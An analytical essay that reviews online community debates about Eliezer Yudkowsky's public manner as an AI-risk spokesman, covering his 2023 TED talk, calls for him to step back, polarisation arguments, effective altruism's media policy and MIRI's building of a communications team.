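Some readers had a candidate in Stuart Russell, an eminent computer scientist at Berkeley. One, a self-described outsider, wondered why LessWrong gave so much weight to Yudkowsky when Russell was also warning about AI and had achieved far more in the field. Another answered that Yudkowsky had founded the site and that it functioned as a kind of fan club. A third explained that the pause letter was as loud as Russell got, and that Yudkowsky had then shown he could be louder.

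A defender asked whether the two men's views differed by more than nuances. The outsider thought they did, and said Russell seemed to believe the control problem could be solved with enough effort. Replacing Yudkowsky with Russell would therefore have changed the message too. The defender still preferred Yudkowsky's version, arguing that most people feel no great need to create a rival to the human race and might see an outright ban as common sense. The defender added that it should not have taken a semi-outsider to raise the idea.

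Another complaint in the thread was about fear, not respectability. One reader thanked the person who had reposted the dialogue, because Yudkowsky's writing had left the reader "spiraling" and too frightened to act. Someone replied that humanity was in a tight spot but could survive it, and that Yudkowsky's way of communicating was "a bit ... much". The frightened reader already took the danger seriously, so a more respectable speaker with the same forecast might have been just as frightening.

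Blue had accused Yudkowsky of a different failure, saying that by Yudkowsky's own admission his warnings had mainly made people interested in AI and helped create OpenAI and DeepMind. One commenter thought this was to his credit, since the leading laboratories might otherwise have grown out of finance or an ordinary technology company with no interest in safety. If blue was right, Yudkowsky had convinced influential people that AI would be powerful but not that they should leave it alone, and better manners would not obviously have prevented that.

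### "Please Be Serious"

Most of the critics in 2023 wanted Yudkowsky to speak differently. More than two years later, the LessWrong post *Please Be Serious* asked him to stop appearing in public altogether. The post must date from after September 2025, when Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published a book, because a commenter described the book as recent.

One post responded to an episode of Doom Debates, a podcast about AI risk. Yudkowsky had accepted $10,000 to debate an anonymous "AI lab director", who interrupted him, shouted and swore. The author conceded that Yudkowsky may have looked sane by comparison, but thought that well-known people should be choosy about whom they appear with in public, because every farce damages their reputation. Yudkowsky had also worn a steampunk costume. He had few traditional credentials and, in the author's opinion, little charisma, so the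 author thought he could not get away with such things and that each appearance hurt the cause. The author thanked him for his contribution to AI safety and hoped he would go on writing, but asked him to "please stop making public appearances".

Some of the evidence was weak. To show that the press had seized on Yudkowsky's clothes, the author cited one paywalled article without having read all of it. The author also quoted Yudkowsky as saying that if it ever looked like a matter of life and death, then "perhaps I will, or more likely simply withdraw from public view". The author took this to mean that he thought humanity was doomed and that his reputation therefore didn't matter. The quote fits at least as well with a belief that his hat made no difference.

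The only number in the post came from a poll on whether people should take Yudkowsky seriously, held on r/samharris, a Reddit forum for people who follow the writer and podcaster Sam Harris. Of 571 respondents, 300 (52.5%) answered "No". The author later called this the best evidence available on whether Yudkowsky persuades a general audience.

The poll is not very good evidence. Its 571 voters had joined a forum about Harris, happened to see the poll and felt like voting, so they were not a random sample, and a margin of error does not correct for that. They had probably heard more about AI risk than most of the public, since Harris had warned about AI and interviewed Yudkowsky. Even a random sample of that size would have had a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. The true figure could then have been anywhere between 48% and 57%, so the poll could not have established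 that a majority was against Yudkowsky.

Even if the r/samharris poll was accurate, it did not test the author's claim. It recorded voters' opinion of Yudkowsky at one moment, so it cannot show whether his appearances had raised or lowered that opinion. The author cited no similar poll about a professor or a calmer campaigner, which would have shown how much of the scepticism was about him and how much was about the idea that AI could kill everyone. The poll does show that hundreds of people on one fairly well-informed forum thought he was not worth taking seriously. That might be useful to a campaigner, but it does not show whether those people would have listened to anyone else.

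A commenter defending Yudkowsky put the share of voters who took him seriously at 45% and called it a good achievement for somebody with such an alarming conclusion. (The share could be as high as 47.5% if everyone who didn't vote "No" was favourable.) The author replied that the question was about seriousness, not agreement, and that one can take a person seriously while rejecting his arguments, as the author did with the Christian philosopher William Lane Craig. This is a fair point about the wording, though voters in an online poll may not observe the distinction.

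### The replies in his defence

The same defender rejected the premise that Yudkowsky lacked credentials, saying he was a famous public intellectual who had founded a large AI nonprofit and written a well-known book, which is much rarer than having a degree. The defender conceded that Yudkowsky was not perfect at explaining a difficult argument, but could not see anybody doing it clearly better. The author suggested Soares and asked whether the defender would like to run a poll on the question and bet on the results. The defender did not want to run one but would have bet on Yudkowsky, guessing that he would rank in the top tenth of the population as a public speaker.

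A commenter who claimed to have no love for Yudkowsky compared him with Richard Stallman, the eccentric programmer who founded the free software movement. That movement also had respectable intellectuals who appeared in public at the same time as Stallman. The commenter argued that Yudkowsky attracts unusual people whom speakers in suits would miss, and that those people have been unusually good at spreading his ideas. The post's author doubted that AI safety needed a special appeal to steampunk enthusiasts. That understates the argument, since these unusual people included many of AI safety's early recruits. But the author feared that the public mostly noticed Yudkowsky's hat, and the argument only works if the public also hears from the people in suits.

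Others objected to the request. One said that telling people how to dress and whom to talk to always felt authoritarian. Another agreed that ordinary clothes would slightly improve Yudkowsky's reputation, and would have wanted them for a meeting with the president but not for an unimportant debate with 17,000 views. A third, who admitted to having no proof, suspected that the public was sick of polished professionals and might trust somebody more casual. The author, who came from Florida, wondered whether people in the San Francisco Bay Area were misjudging how everyone else would react to the costume.

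The plea also assumed that Yudkowsky was better in writing than in person, but not everyone agreed. In *Book Review*, a LessWrong post about David McRaney's *How Minds Change*, the reviewer said Yudkowsky's writing was so dense that it sometimes took several readings, and thought the community's way of communicating suited only a particular kind of person. An EA Forum user said one of his recorded conversations had taught them his views more efficiently than his posts, and wanted him to record more of them.

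The same author also posted *Please Be Serious* on the EA Forum, where one of the two comments supported the complaint but disliked its tone. The commenter had recently heard Yudkowsky on *The Ezra Klein Show*, the New York Times podcast, and thought he had clearly not prepared and was at times defensive and incredulous. This criticism is more serious than the one about the costume, because the show reaches many of the educated listeners whom advocates of AI regulation most want to convince, and because he could have prepared.

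### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky replied to this kind of criticism in another LessWrong thread, from 2025 at the earliest, whose author asked why he made abrasive public remarks. The questioner cited an EA Forum comment about timelines, or forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, and remembered him saying that effective altruists who had shortened their timelines only after ChatGPT had the intelligence of a houseplant. Yudkowsky said this was inaccurate. Someone had asked whether people deserved credit for saying in 2025 that powerful AI was less than thirty years away, and he had answered that saying so showed only that they were more intelligent than a potted plant. He advised the questioner to ask a language model to explain the difference.

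The questioner apologised for the misquotation but noted that the original comment stood at −43 votes, the only negative score under that post. Yudkowsky's actual words were that such people were cleverer than a plant, but readers took this as an insult, and the questioner felt insulted again by the advice about the language model. The episode resembles what critics complained of in April 2023, because Yudkowsky wrote a sentence that was defensible if read literally but offensive if read in the ordinary way, and then corrected the reader.

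Yudkowsky wrote that "being very polite about the house burning down wasn't working", and that rudeness might not work either but took less time. He said the main plan was for other people to talk to "those sorts of audiences", and that there was plausibly some benefit in having one person who said things straight. He added that he was tired, and that if he had to be polite he would just stop talking.

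A commenter found this disappointing. MIRI was asking for donations partly to pay for public outreach, and Yudkowsky was giving interviews and kept a separate Twitter account for a wider audience, so his manner seemed to be part of the job. He answered that he had already tried to improve when he was younger and less tired, and that "I have no reason to believe things go better on the 13th try". Someone who had met him ten years before remembered that when they asked him for his timelines over lunch, he blew a raspberry and fell asleep. If he was as tired then as he is now, tiredness does not explain much of the change from politeness to rudeness.

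The questioner had come to accept part of Yudkowsky's defence, because enough other people said his stronger language about the danger had helped them, even though it had not helped the questioner. It still seemed pointless to the questioner when Yudkowsky took extra time to put somebody down. His defence doesn't cover those insults. Saying plainly that AI may kill everyone can serve as a warning, but comparing people who have begun to worry about it to a plant discourages them just as they are moving towards his view.

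Nobody was in a good position to make Yudkowsky stop appearing. In an EA Forum comment collected under *All of EliezerYudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, he described a one-time gift of cryptocurrency that had not come through MIRI. As he understood it, the donor partly wanted him to have enough savings to feel freer to speak his mind or change it. The gift would also make it harder for a worried funder to restrain him. He added that he had already sharply changed MIRI's public mission twice, once by telling its main financial supporter that the premise behind the supporter's donations was wrong.

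### The 2025 book and the other speakers

MIRI partly did what Yudkowsky described. Bourgon, its chief executive, found an unexpectedly attentive audience at the Senate forum in 2023. A calm speaker from MIRI with the same basic message as its founder could evidently get a hearing in Washington, even while critics were worrying about him. This weakens Yudkowsky's claim that politeness had failed, though ChatGPT had by then made people more willing to listen.

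In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares had run MIRI for years, and *Please Be Serious* described him as a little more charismatic than Yudkowsky and equally familiar with the arguments. The book made Soares a second public advocate for a ban. But Yudkowsky, whom critics wanted to step aside, remained a spokesman too and appeared on *The Ezra Klein Show*.

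The forum posts did not change how opponents saw the community. On 25 November 2025, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the AI safety community had no single text or standard argument to which they could respond. They named Yudkowsky as its central figure and then turned to his book with Soares. They run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics tell them that their work will destroy the world, so they had an interest in choosing a striking opponent. Even so, they treated his case as the closest thing to the community's shared one, as his critics on LessWrong had feared. They wanted someone to argue with, and Yudkowsky would have served that purpose just as well if he had dressed better.

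The book also revived an old worry about false alarms. In a comment on *Conversation among Cade Metz Michael Vassar Jessica Taylor*, a LessWrong user feared the movement would lose credibility if today's language models did not become the superintelligence Yudkowsky had warned about. The user doubted that credibility works this way, since it often doesn't seem to in other fields, but still wished that someone more prominent would endorse the book's thesis while saying clearly that superintelligence might take much longer.

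## The TED talk and the claim that Yudkowsky polarises audiences

About three weeks after the TIME article, Yudkowsky spoke at TED, which publishes its talks online for a general audience. People who worried about AI watched the recording partly to see how he came across. One admirer among them concluded that he was turning people against the cause, and explained why more fully than most of those who had complained about his manner in April.

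### The talk

The conference ran from 17 to 21 April 2023, and Yudkowsky tweeted about his talk on Tuesday the 18th. He told the audience he had learned only on Friday that he needed to be there, so he probably had about four days to prepare. He had six minutes to speak and used no slides.

The EA Forum post *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* has the full text. Yudkowsky said that he had more or less founded the field of alignment two decades earlier and thought he had failed. His "wild guess" was that AI smarter than humanity would arrive after at most two more breakthroughs the size of the transformer, the design behind current language models. He compared a conflict with such an AI to a game against Stockfish, a top chess program. Nobody can predict its moves, but everybody knows it will win.

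He also repeated the policy from TIME in one sentence, making clear that the target would be an unmonitored data centre in a country outside the agreement and leaving out the passage about nuclear exchange.

The host then questioned Yudkowsky for several minutes, saying that some people in AI worried he could be a very destructive figure and asking whether he thought anything was justified to stop AI. Yudkowsky answered that stopping AI required states and international agreements, and that the "killer argument" against violence by individuals was that it would not work. Listeners who already feared him might have wanted to hear that it would also be wrong.

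At first only people with access to the conference website could watch the recording. In early May a local TEDx group in India put it on YouTube, apparently by accident. The LessWrong user bayesed (2023) linked to the video on 7 May in *TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, and the comments there became the main discussion of the talk. The video soon disappeared from the group's channel. TED's podcast carried the official version, Yudkowsky's *Will superintelligent AI end the world?* (2023), on 11 July. TED gives the length as 10 minutes 32 seconds, including the questions. One reader joked that the answer to any headline with a question mark is no, and guessed that Yudkowsky would have preferred a statement as the title.

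Viewers described uneasy laughter during the talk and an enthusiastic standing ovation at the end. They disagreed about why people laughed. One thought the laughter came where an ordinary TED speaker would have paused for a joke, and that Yudkowsky had not had time to rehearse the pauses. Another thought people laugh at a threat they can't ignore but don't want to act on. At least one laugh was plainly friendly. It came when the host asked how likely AIs were to devise something more devious than Yudkowsky could predict, and Yudkowsky asked whether the host meant the part about AIs being smarter than him, and pulled a stupid face.

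### The admirer's complaint

The critic had entered the field because of Yudkowsky and called him one of the smartest and best-intentioned people alive. They thought the TED talk was much better than any of his other appearances, which they credited to the short format and TED's coaching, but "still terrible". They had mistaken it for a TEDx talk and thought it was perhaps the worst TEDx talk they had seen.

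"He is not a good public speaker," the critic wrote of Yudkowsky, adding that having him as the public face of the movement would probably be "devastating". The critic knew the talk had been given at short notice but did not blame its faults on that. They thought he lacked the skills to address the public, which are very different from those needed to talk to one's own circle. They wanted him to improve rapidly or step aside, since they believed many others had more talent for it. The critic named none of these people, and admitted having been afraid to say any of this in the community.

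The critic worried that Yudkowsky was polarising people, which would be worse than boring them, as bad speakers usually do. The critic meant that people were hardening into opposed camps on AI development itself, whatever their politics. In the critic's view, Yudkowsky's approach made listeners want to disagree with him, so they would look for counterarguments and, because of confirmation bias, give them more weight than his arguments. The critic thought such a split was very hard to undo and that there was no time to undo it.

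This makes a bad appearance worse than a missed opportunity, because a listener who comes away with reasons to dismiss AI risk will be harder to persuade later than one who has never heard of it.

### Why disrespect might harden people

*AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a LessWrong post from the same spring, makes the argument in more detail. Its author had done academic research on cognitive biases and feared that AI would go the way of climate change in the United States, where roughly half the public grew more sceptical while the evidence and expert opinion were converging. They blamed this on motivated reasoning and confirmation bias, reinforced by the social rewards of agreeing with one's friends.

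The author did not blame the "backfire effect", in which contrary evidence strengthens a person's original belief, because it seems to occur only in some situations. Facts and arguments can therefore still persuade people, provided that the speaker does not give them a motive to resist, for example by implying that they are idiots. The author thought this was hard to avoid for anyone who has considered a subject a thousand times as much as their listeners, because the listeners notice the lack of respect without working out where it comes from.

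Overstating one's certainty has the same effect, and gives listeners an excuse to decide the speaker is the idiot. The author allowed that Yudkowsky might be rational to put doom at 99% under certain assumptions, but an audience will not wait for him to explain them all and will "assume he's crazy".

The climate example shows that mounting evidence does not guarantee agreement, but it does not show that rude or overconfident experts caused the disagreement. The graph in the post came from a study of polarisation between the American political parties, and the author admitted that the reasons for the shift on climate were unclear. The author also thought it an advantage that views about AI did not yet follow party lines.

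The author had better evidence from a private conversation, though it concerned only one person. A close friend who had worked at DeepMind thought that powerful AI was about thirty years off, if it ever came. Their first real exchange about the danger went badly. For the next one, the author resolved to listen, stay calm and present the arguments gently, and they found that they disagreed mainly about timelines. The speaker, the listener and the subject were the same, so the change of manner probably helped, although the friend had also had time to think. But the friend was not persuaded, and still thought that people who went on about extinction seemed like a cult.

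If certainty alone insults an audience, Yudkowsky could not solve the problem by being nicer. He would have to express less confidence than he felt, which his defenders had already called dishonest after the TIME article, or let someone less certain speak instead.

Mistakes, as well as contempt, can turn people against a speaker. A former admirer on LessWrong described going from thinking Yudkowsky was a genius to laughing at his latest catastrophe. The change began when they noticed that he was wrong about some things, which made it easier to question the rest.

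One commenter in the TED thread questioned whether polarisation was bad. They suggested that if AI safety became a tribal identity, its members would reflexively support it against their enemies, which might delay the technology for long enough. The critic replied that governments were unlikely to regulate if half the experts thought regulation was a terrible idea, and that some people in the industry might charge ahead just to spite the "irritating doomers". A tribe can block things, but the proposals from Yudkowsky and the pause letter needed governments to act, so the critic's objection seems right in their case.

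### The ovation and the case for sincerity

The first person to reply to the critic pointed to the standing ovation and guessed that the audience had seen Yudkowsky as genuine, because he showed raw emotion, spoke bluntly and never seemed to be seeking status. Yudkowsky fitted the familiar figure of the scientist who warns of disaster, whom people don't expect to be a skilled speaker.

The writer granted that a more experienced speaker could make the ideas seem more respectable, but thought they might also seem less serious. When a polished person argues for a respectable idea, listeners may suspect an ulterior motive, but they had no such reason to suspect Yudkowsky. A professional might have to pretend to be unpolished to get the same reception. The writer proposed putting forward both talented communicators and unpolished experts.

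The ovation is good evidence against the claim that Yudkowsky speaks poorly, but weak evidence against the claim that he polarises audiences. The people in the room had chosen to attend a TED conference, while the critic was thinking of commentators who came across his remarks elsewhere. One viewer was disturbed that anybody would applaud such a dire warning so enthusiastically. Another replied that they were applauding him for trying to save humanity. Both may be right, and neither view requires the audience to have believed him.

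A speaker can also get an ovation while polarising the audience. Suppose a hundred people all rate their worry about AI at 5 out of 10. After one speaker, seventy of them rise to 8 and thirty fall to 2, so the average becomes 6.2. After another speaker, everybody rises to 6. The first speaker has raised the average more and would get louder applause, but has also created thirty opponents. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who the thirty are. It would matter a lot to a campaigner if they ran AI companies or sat on the relevant committees.

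Sincerity may also put people off. One reader of the transcript thought Yudkowsky seemed hysterical, though with every justification, and that his manner and unwelcome message together created distance. The reader would have preferred him to be calm or grieving, make eye contact, and speak in a slower, deeper voice. The reader recalled that the astronomer in *Don't Look Up* loses the audience when she shouts on television that everyone is going to die, even though she is right.

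One commenter, who worked in education at a national level, had written a book to help teachers use ChatGPT, with a chapter on the risks, and ended each talk to teachers with a few words about them. They thought a less doom-laden attitude would reach a larger audience, but that nobody should fake one. They suggested that the community might choose its public voices partly by how well they communicate. In their view, Yudkowsky was close to despair and had gone too far in his own thinking to reach newcomers, though he was at his strongest when he sounded sincerely angry.

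That advice avoids the choice between honesty and effectiveness, because a person who gives teachers a measured warning is not hiding anything if they hold a measured view. It leaves open who would choose, and several people in the thread were already suggesting popular science educators, charismatic political figures and a film as alternatives.

### From poor skills to condescension

The critic called the reply about sincerity an excellent point and changed their mind about a good deal. They now noticed that this talk had not really sounded condescending, unlike every other presentation they had seen from Yudkowsky. They believed that condescension and other signs of disrespect created polarisation, so perhaps he did not need to improve further as a speaker, and sounding unpolished "might be perfectly fine". They still suspected that he needed to learn not to sound hostile and condescending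 in conversation.

The revised claim is more precise and more plausible, but the TED talk that prompted the complaint no longer supports it. If the critic is right, Yudkowsky avoided the mistake in that talk, and the sensible remedy would be to book him for short speeches rather than ask him to step aside.

The evidence about Yudkowsky's conversations was mixed. Two people in the thread thought he had done well on Lex Fridman's podcast, and one of them preferred it to the talk. But in April a LessWrong user had thought, after the same interview, that he and Fridman could hardly stand each other. The second half of the TED video was also a conversation, and in the transcript he is patient with a host who has just suggested that he might be dangerous. He is also hard to follow, which can lose listeners without insulting them. Asked how an AI might kill people, he moved quickly from a virus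 that makes humans easier to persuade to artificial blood cells with tiny sapphire vessels, and a viewer complained that nanotechnology sounded like science fiction.

The one near-comparison with another speaker comes from the economics podcast EconTalk. Its host, Russ Roberts, had been highly sceptical of AI risk, and the LessWrong post on AI scares described him as "pretty much won over" after he interviewed the writer Erik Hoel, who explained the danger gently but still discussed extinction. Yudkowsky was also a guest on the show, and a listener who mostly shared his pessimism called that conversation a train wreck. The two reports fit the critic's theory, but the first is about whether Roberts changed his mind and the second is about how the conversation went.

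### A polarising speaker or a prominent one

Another commenter disagreed and thought Yudkowsky was good at avoiding polarising statements without compromising his beliefs, and that it was Hinton who made politically coded remarks. They asked whether the critic had a control to compare Yudkowsky with, and suspected that the polarising effect was confounded.

The critic replied that political polarisation was a different matter, and that other commentators often mentioned Yudkowsky's statements with apparent anger or contempt. The critic accepted that this might be because he was the loudest voice, since better-known people attract more hostility, but thought the effect was too strong for that to explain. Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Stephen Hawking had all received real press coverage for their warnings, but they had spoken in more general and less strident terms, and the critic had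 not heard angry opponents use their statements as examples.

The number of angry mentions doesn't show how polarising a speaker is, because it also depends on how many people heard the speaker. If ten million people hear one speaker and 2% are put off, that is 200,000 people. If one million hear another and 5% are put off, that is 50,000. The first speaker will seem four times as polarising to anyone who follows the argument online, though the second is two and a half times as likely to put off a given listener. Nobody in the thread knew how many people had heard each speaker or what proportion had reacted badly.

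Even the proportions would not be enough, because the speakers were saying different things. An opponent looking for something to attack would pick Yudkowsky's proposal of airstrikes over a vaguer warning, even if he had made it courteously. The critic's explanation that the others were "less strident" mixes tone with content.

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and a critic of the current technology, spoke at the same TED conference as Yudkowsky in April 2023 and also took questions afterwards. In *The urgent risks of runaway AI* (Marcus, 2023), he warned about misinformation and unreliable systems and called for a global nonprofit body to regulate AI. The two talks are hard to compare fairly, because if viewers were kinder to Marcus, they might have preferred his manner or just found his message easier to accept.

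To separate these causes, a researcher would have to assign people at random to groups. One group would watch Yudkowsky, one would watch another speaker deliver the same script, and one would watch Yudkowsky deliver a milder script. A fourth would see nothing about AI, to show how much opinions drift without any warning. Comparing a prepared talk by Yudkowsky with an interview would directly test the critic's revised claim. Because the critic feared lasting opposition, the researcher would need to record each person's opinion beforehand and again some weeks later. The researcher would also need to count the people who became less concerned, as well as measure the average change.

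Such an experiment would still miss the reactions of people who never heard the original and know a speaker's words only from opponents' quotations, which is where the critic had seen most of the anger. A later LessWrong post, *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, conceded that it is hard to judge how much a given statement promotes enmity, or whether the benefits of open discussion outweigh the harm.

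## Calls for trained communicators and a media plan

Calls for Yudkowsky to step aside raised the question of who would speak in his place. In mid-2023 the LessWrong user Ras1513 asked why the community had nobody ready, in a post titled *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023). Ras1513 had read the site for about ten years without taking part, and had noticed a flurry of posts that spring about how to explain AI risk to people outside the community.

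Ras1513 complained that the community had not prepared for the public to take an interest in AI risk, but did not think it should have campaigned before then and accepted that it had tried hard to reach experts. Ras1513 imagined a second line of work, from about 2010 to 2020, in which people would have trained media speakers, written accessible material for every level of education, and worked out answers to each common objection and foreseeable headline. They would also have funded policy advocates and built contacts in government. Ras1513 thought that in twenty years they could have placed a generation of sympathetic people in policy jobs, as the Federalist Society had done for conservative lawyers in the United States, and that this would have been much easier than training alignment researchers.

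One reader complained of hindsight bias. Ras1513 had already called the answer obvious only "in retrospect", and added a note at the top saying that the question was genuine and not meant to blame anyone.

### Why so little was ready

The most common explanation was that there had been too few people. Someone who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, described a discussion there in about 2019. Staff saw that AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as bias, were becoming hostile to each other, and expected a public fight once worries about AI became mainstream. The commenter proposed that the two camps visit each other's conferences and write papers in each other's language, but nobody had time. A project to test public messages about extinction risks failed for the same reason. The philosopher Toby Ord was then writing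 *The Precipice*, a book about such risks, and the commenter still thought this was a better use of Ord's time, because people at the United Nations had read it.

Another commenter listed people who had already been talking to outsiders for years. Rob Miles had made YouTube videos about alignment since 2017, and Kelsey Piper had written for the news site Vox since 2018. The commenter questioned whether the community should have told technical researchers, mostly computer scientists with no special gift for talking to people, to plan a media campaign. They also argued that the plan would have become outdated every couple of years, because nobody knew which policies the campaign would call for.

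Several people also recalled that in the early 2000s the community had usually expected the danger to come from a brilliant person building a powerful AI in a basement, with insight mattering far more than money. Lobbying a government about an unknown person would have had little point. Ras1513 had not known this and found it persuasive, but pointed out that the later language models had still left two or three years to prepare. The reply was that the public had barely noticed those models, so nobody could tell when ordinary people would start to care.

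These explanations account for a lack of effort, but not for why people who wanted to do outreach were put off. A volunteer who had spent two and a half years organising AI Safety Info, a website that answers newcomers' questions, said the subculture had many more thinkers than doers, and the thinkers had sometimes actively discouraged broad outreach. Someone else said that people around MIRI and LessWrong had more or less resisted mass persuasion as a distraction from technical work or a threat to clear thinking. In 2022 a contest for short arguments about AI risk caused a row on LessWrong because it looked too much like advocacy. One of the organisers thought nearly all the entries were poor, but said the row had a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to do the sort of work that many users now considered necessary.

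Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, was among those who saw the change coming. He wrote that he had cut back his technical work in 2022 to focus on outreach. Before ChatGPT came out, he had met well-connected people at a party who were growing anxious about AI. He started an overview of catastrophic risks and a textbook, and held back one finished paper for months so that it would come out with GPT-4. His example shows that people could prepare in 2022, though it is harder to say what he could usefully have written in 2012.

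Others rejected the premise. One commenter thought public communication had gone very well since ChatGPT, citing sympathetic newspaper articles, favourable polls and the British government's spending of millions on AI safety, and argued that only someone who believed survival required strict international treaties could call the result a failure. Another, who had spent about eighteen months in Washington, added that many people there worked on AI policy in ordinary think-tank or government jobs, most of them since before 2022. This commenter knew ten or twenty of them well and had met perhaps a hundred. Few spent time on LessWrong, and they tended to put the risk of extinction at 0.5–10%, compared with the 30% or more common on the site.

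Ras1513 was encouraged, and concluded that LessWrong had not been the centre of activity after all. The community had policy staff and written material that many LessWrong users had never heard about, which partly answers the complaint. But nobody described a group of trained speakers who could have done the interviews that Yudkowsky was getting.

### Effective altruism's caution with journalists

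Effective altruists had been arguing about a similar gap before Yudkowsky went on Bankless. In 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's conferences and main forum, set out a "fidelity model". It reasoned that news reports are usually too simple to convey the movement's subtle ideas, so talking to a journalist is seldom worthwhile unless the speaker is qualified and the outlet is sure to report the ideas accurately. In 2022 a forum post on behalf of staff at three effective altruist organisations, *EA will likely get more attention soon*, conceded that most organisations had made little or no effort to get coverage for several years. The staff thought this had made sense for each organisation but had lost the movement chances to explain itself. They had begun working with a communications firm.

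On 3 December, three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy, Arepo (2022) argued in *Revisiting EA's media policy* that nobody had tested the fidelity model. Arepo wrote that when supporters keep quiet, critics supply most of the coverage. Arepo also complained that the big publicity campaigns had promoted two people, Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill, when conference organisers and publicists could have spread the attention more widely. If either man lost his reputation, the movement would suffer, and Bankman-Fried had been one of the few others it encouraged to give interviews. Arepo thought the pressure might be bad for MacAskill too.

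Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, agreed that the policy was too centralised but defended the advice. He said almost everyone he knew who had given an interview about the community in the past ten years had regretted it, because journalists twisted their words and gave them no chance to object. Sebastian Schwiecker, who founded a German donation platform, had spoken to perhaps twenty or thirty journalists in three years without refusing any, and had no complaints. He noted that he mostly discussed donations to the world's poor, which is an easier subject. Another user suggested, partly as a joke, that effective altruists flip a coin for each interview request and compare the resulting articles. Nobody had done anything like this, so both sides were relying on anecdotes from people who had discussed different topics with different journalists.

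Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thought Arepo had overstated the centre's power. He said that he and others had been looking for more public figures, but that the job was unpleasant and difficult and a couple of people would nearly always receive most of the attention. He also pointed out that only about 5% of members had joined through the media, though most people had heard of the movement that way. Staying out of the news might therefore let the movement keep 95% of its recruits but only a fifth of its enemies. Arepo doubted that people can accurately report what first interested them in something.

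Todd's argument is much weaker for a campaign against AI risk than for a movement that wants members, because the campaign needs laws and therefore support from millions of people who will never join a movement. Caution also does more harm over time because, as one commenter pointed out, people who avoid journalists do not learn how to talk to them. One forum user said that the centre had privately discouraged them from giving interviews but, after hearing their reasons, had accepted the decision and provided media training. At another point the centre told members that it had no capacity for advice or training but might have some in a few weeks.

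### The case for going to the public

In spring 2023 a LessWrong user argued that the community had given up on persuading the public without trying. The user had avoided discussing AI risk with friends outside technology, expecting them to be as hard to convince as the AI enthusiasts on Twitter. When the user did raise it, the friends agreed at once and finished some of the arguments themselves. They had assumed that something like this would happen one day, and ChatGPT had made it feel close. Films like *The Terminator* had apparently not made the idea seem ridiculous to them.

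The user answered four objections. To people who said that outsiders would not understand, the user replied that they already did. Others wanted to save their warnings for the right moment, but the user argued that a campaign takes months to prepare, so they would have to start early anyway. Some feared angering the AI companies. The user saw no sign that the companies had adopted any safety measure out of goodwill towards the community, and thought regulation and social stigma were more promising. The last objection was that a public warning might tempt governments to build dangerous AI themselves. The user took this seriously but expected governments to notice AI anyway, and preferred that they hear about its dangers at the same time.

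The user's larger complaint was poor coordination. The user said that many people should have proofread Yudkowsky's TIME article, and that nobody had a reliable way to find out what he was planning. Frightened people were already forming their own groups, and the user expected a large movement to grow with or without the community's guidance. The user put $1,000 into a Reddit forum for discussing strategy, but admitted that something with wider approval would be better.

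The evidence that the public already agreed was weak. It consisted of the user's own conversations and similar reports from other enthusiasts, and people often agree with a worried friend. The user also compared these listeners to casual Christians who believe in hell and sin anyway. If that is right, getting people to act is harder than getting them to agree. In the thread about being unprepared, one commenter argued that outreach would go badly until somebody had a good plan to offer. Ras1513 thought that measures to slow AI down were worth asking for even without a complete solution.

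### Who might speak instead

Across these discussions people proposed several kinds of speaker, and each proposal met an objection.

- Academics such as Russell have a standing in computer science that Yudkowsky lacks. But a professor brings different opinions, and may be an authority on something else. In 2026 a LessWrong commenter complained that the public consults famous builders of neural networks about superintelligence, which the commenter regarded as a separate subject.
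- Science educators know how to explain difficult things to a large audience. A commenter feared that popularisers from LessWrong would add the site's more exotic ideas, about consciousness or decision theory, which are harder to defend than the basic case.
- Politicians can change the law, and one commenter was almost certain that a candidate in the 2024 presidential election would take up AI. Another replied that consultants might pick the promise because it polled well, and that nobody would have to keep it.
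- An OpenAI employee wanted at least one person with solid Washington credentials to become a public rallying point for people worried about an AI takeover. The same employee noted that people in Washington often cannot talk about their work, and most of them would presumably give a lower estimate of the risk than Yudkowsky does.
- Professional communicators have the skills that researchers lack. The objection is that listeners may notice the technique and trust them less.

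The last of these was the easiest for an organisation to act on, since it could simply advertise a job.

### MIRI hires a communications team

MIRI needed more communicators in 2023 because journalists wanted more interviews than it could supply. In a comment on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, one reader wondered whether staff hired for their technical knowledge and optimism about solving alignment could switch to outreach. In practice, MIRI recruited new people. Rob Bensinger had done most of its communications alone since 2014, and Gretta Duleba joined him full-time as manager in September 2023. They hired three more people in early 2024, including the writer Mitchell Howe, whose *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* describes the team's first year.

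Duleba published the team's strategy in May 2024. MIRI aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down worldwide development of the most advanced AI. Its main audience was policymakers and their staff, followed by the advisers they trust, especially those with national security experience, and the general public. It still wanted to argue with technical people, because they were the ones who could catch its mistakes. The team planned durable material, such as a website and a book, to back up its interviews and social media posts.

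Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic, stay within the range of respectable opinion and save up credibility. She declined, writing that plenty of other organisations were already doing that, and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public. She thought audiences were tired of politics as usual and "know when they're being manipulated", and that polite half-measures would never produce a worldwide halt. She accepted that officials might stop inviting MIRI for a while.

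She offered no evidence about audiences, and some of these claims are easier to believe if one already shares MIRI's forecast. But the strategy separated better communication from a softer message, which Yudkowsky's critics had often conflated. MIRI wanted better communicators and did not intend to soften what they said.

The strategy also addressed the complaint about Yudkowsky more directly than he had. MIRI was not trying to make him more famous, "quite the opposite", because his limited time and energy already constrained what MIRI could do. It was willing to invest heavily in another spokesperson if it could find one. That person needed outstanding communication skills, a habit of using only valid arguments, and agreement with MIRI, and few candidates had all three. The team had come to think it was easier to explain AI risk to a good writer than to teach good writing to someone who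 already agreed.

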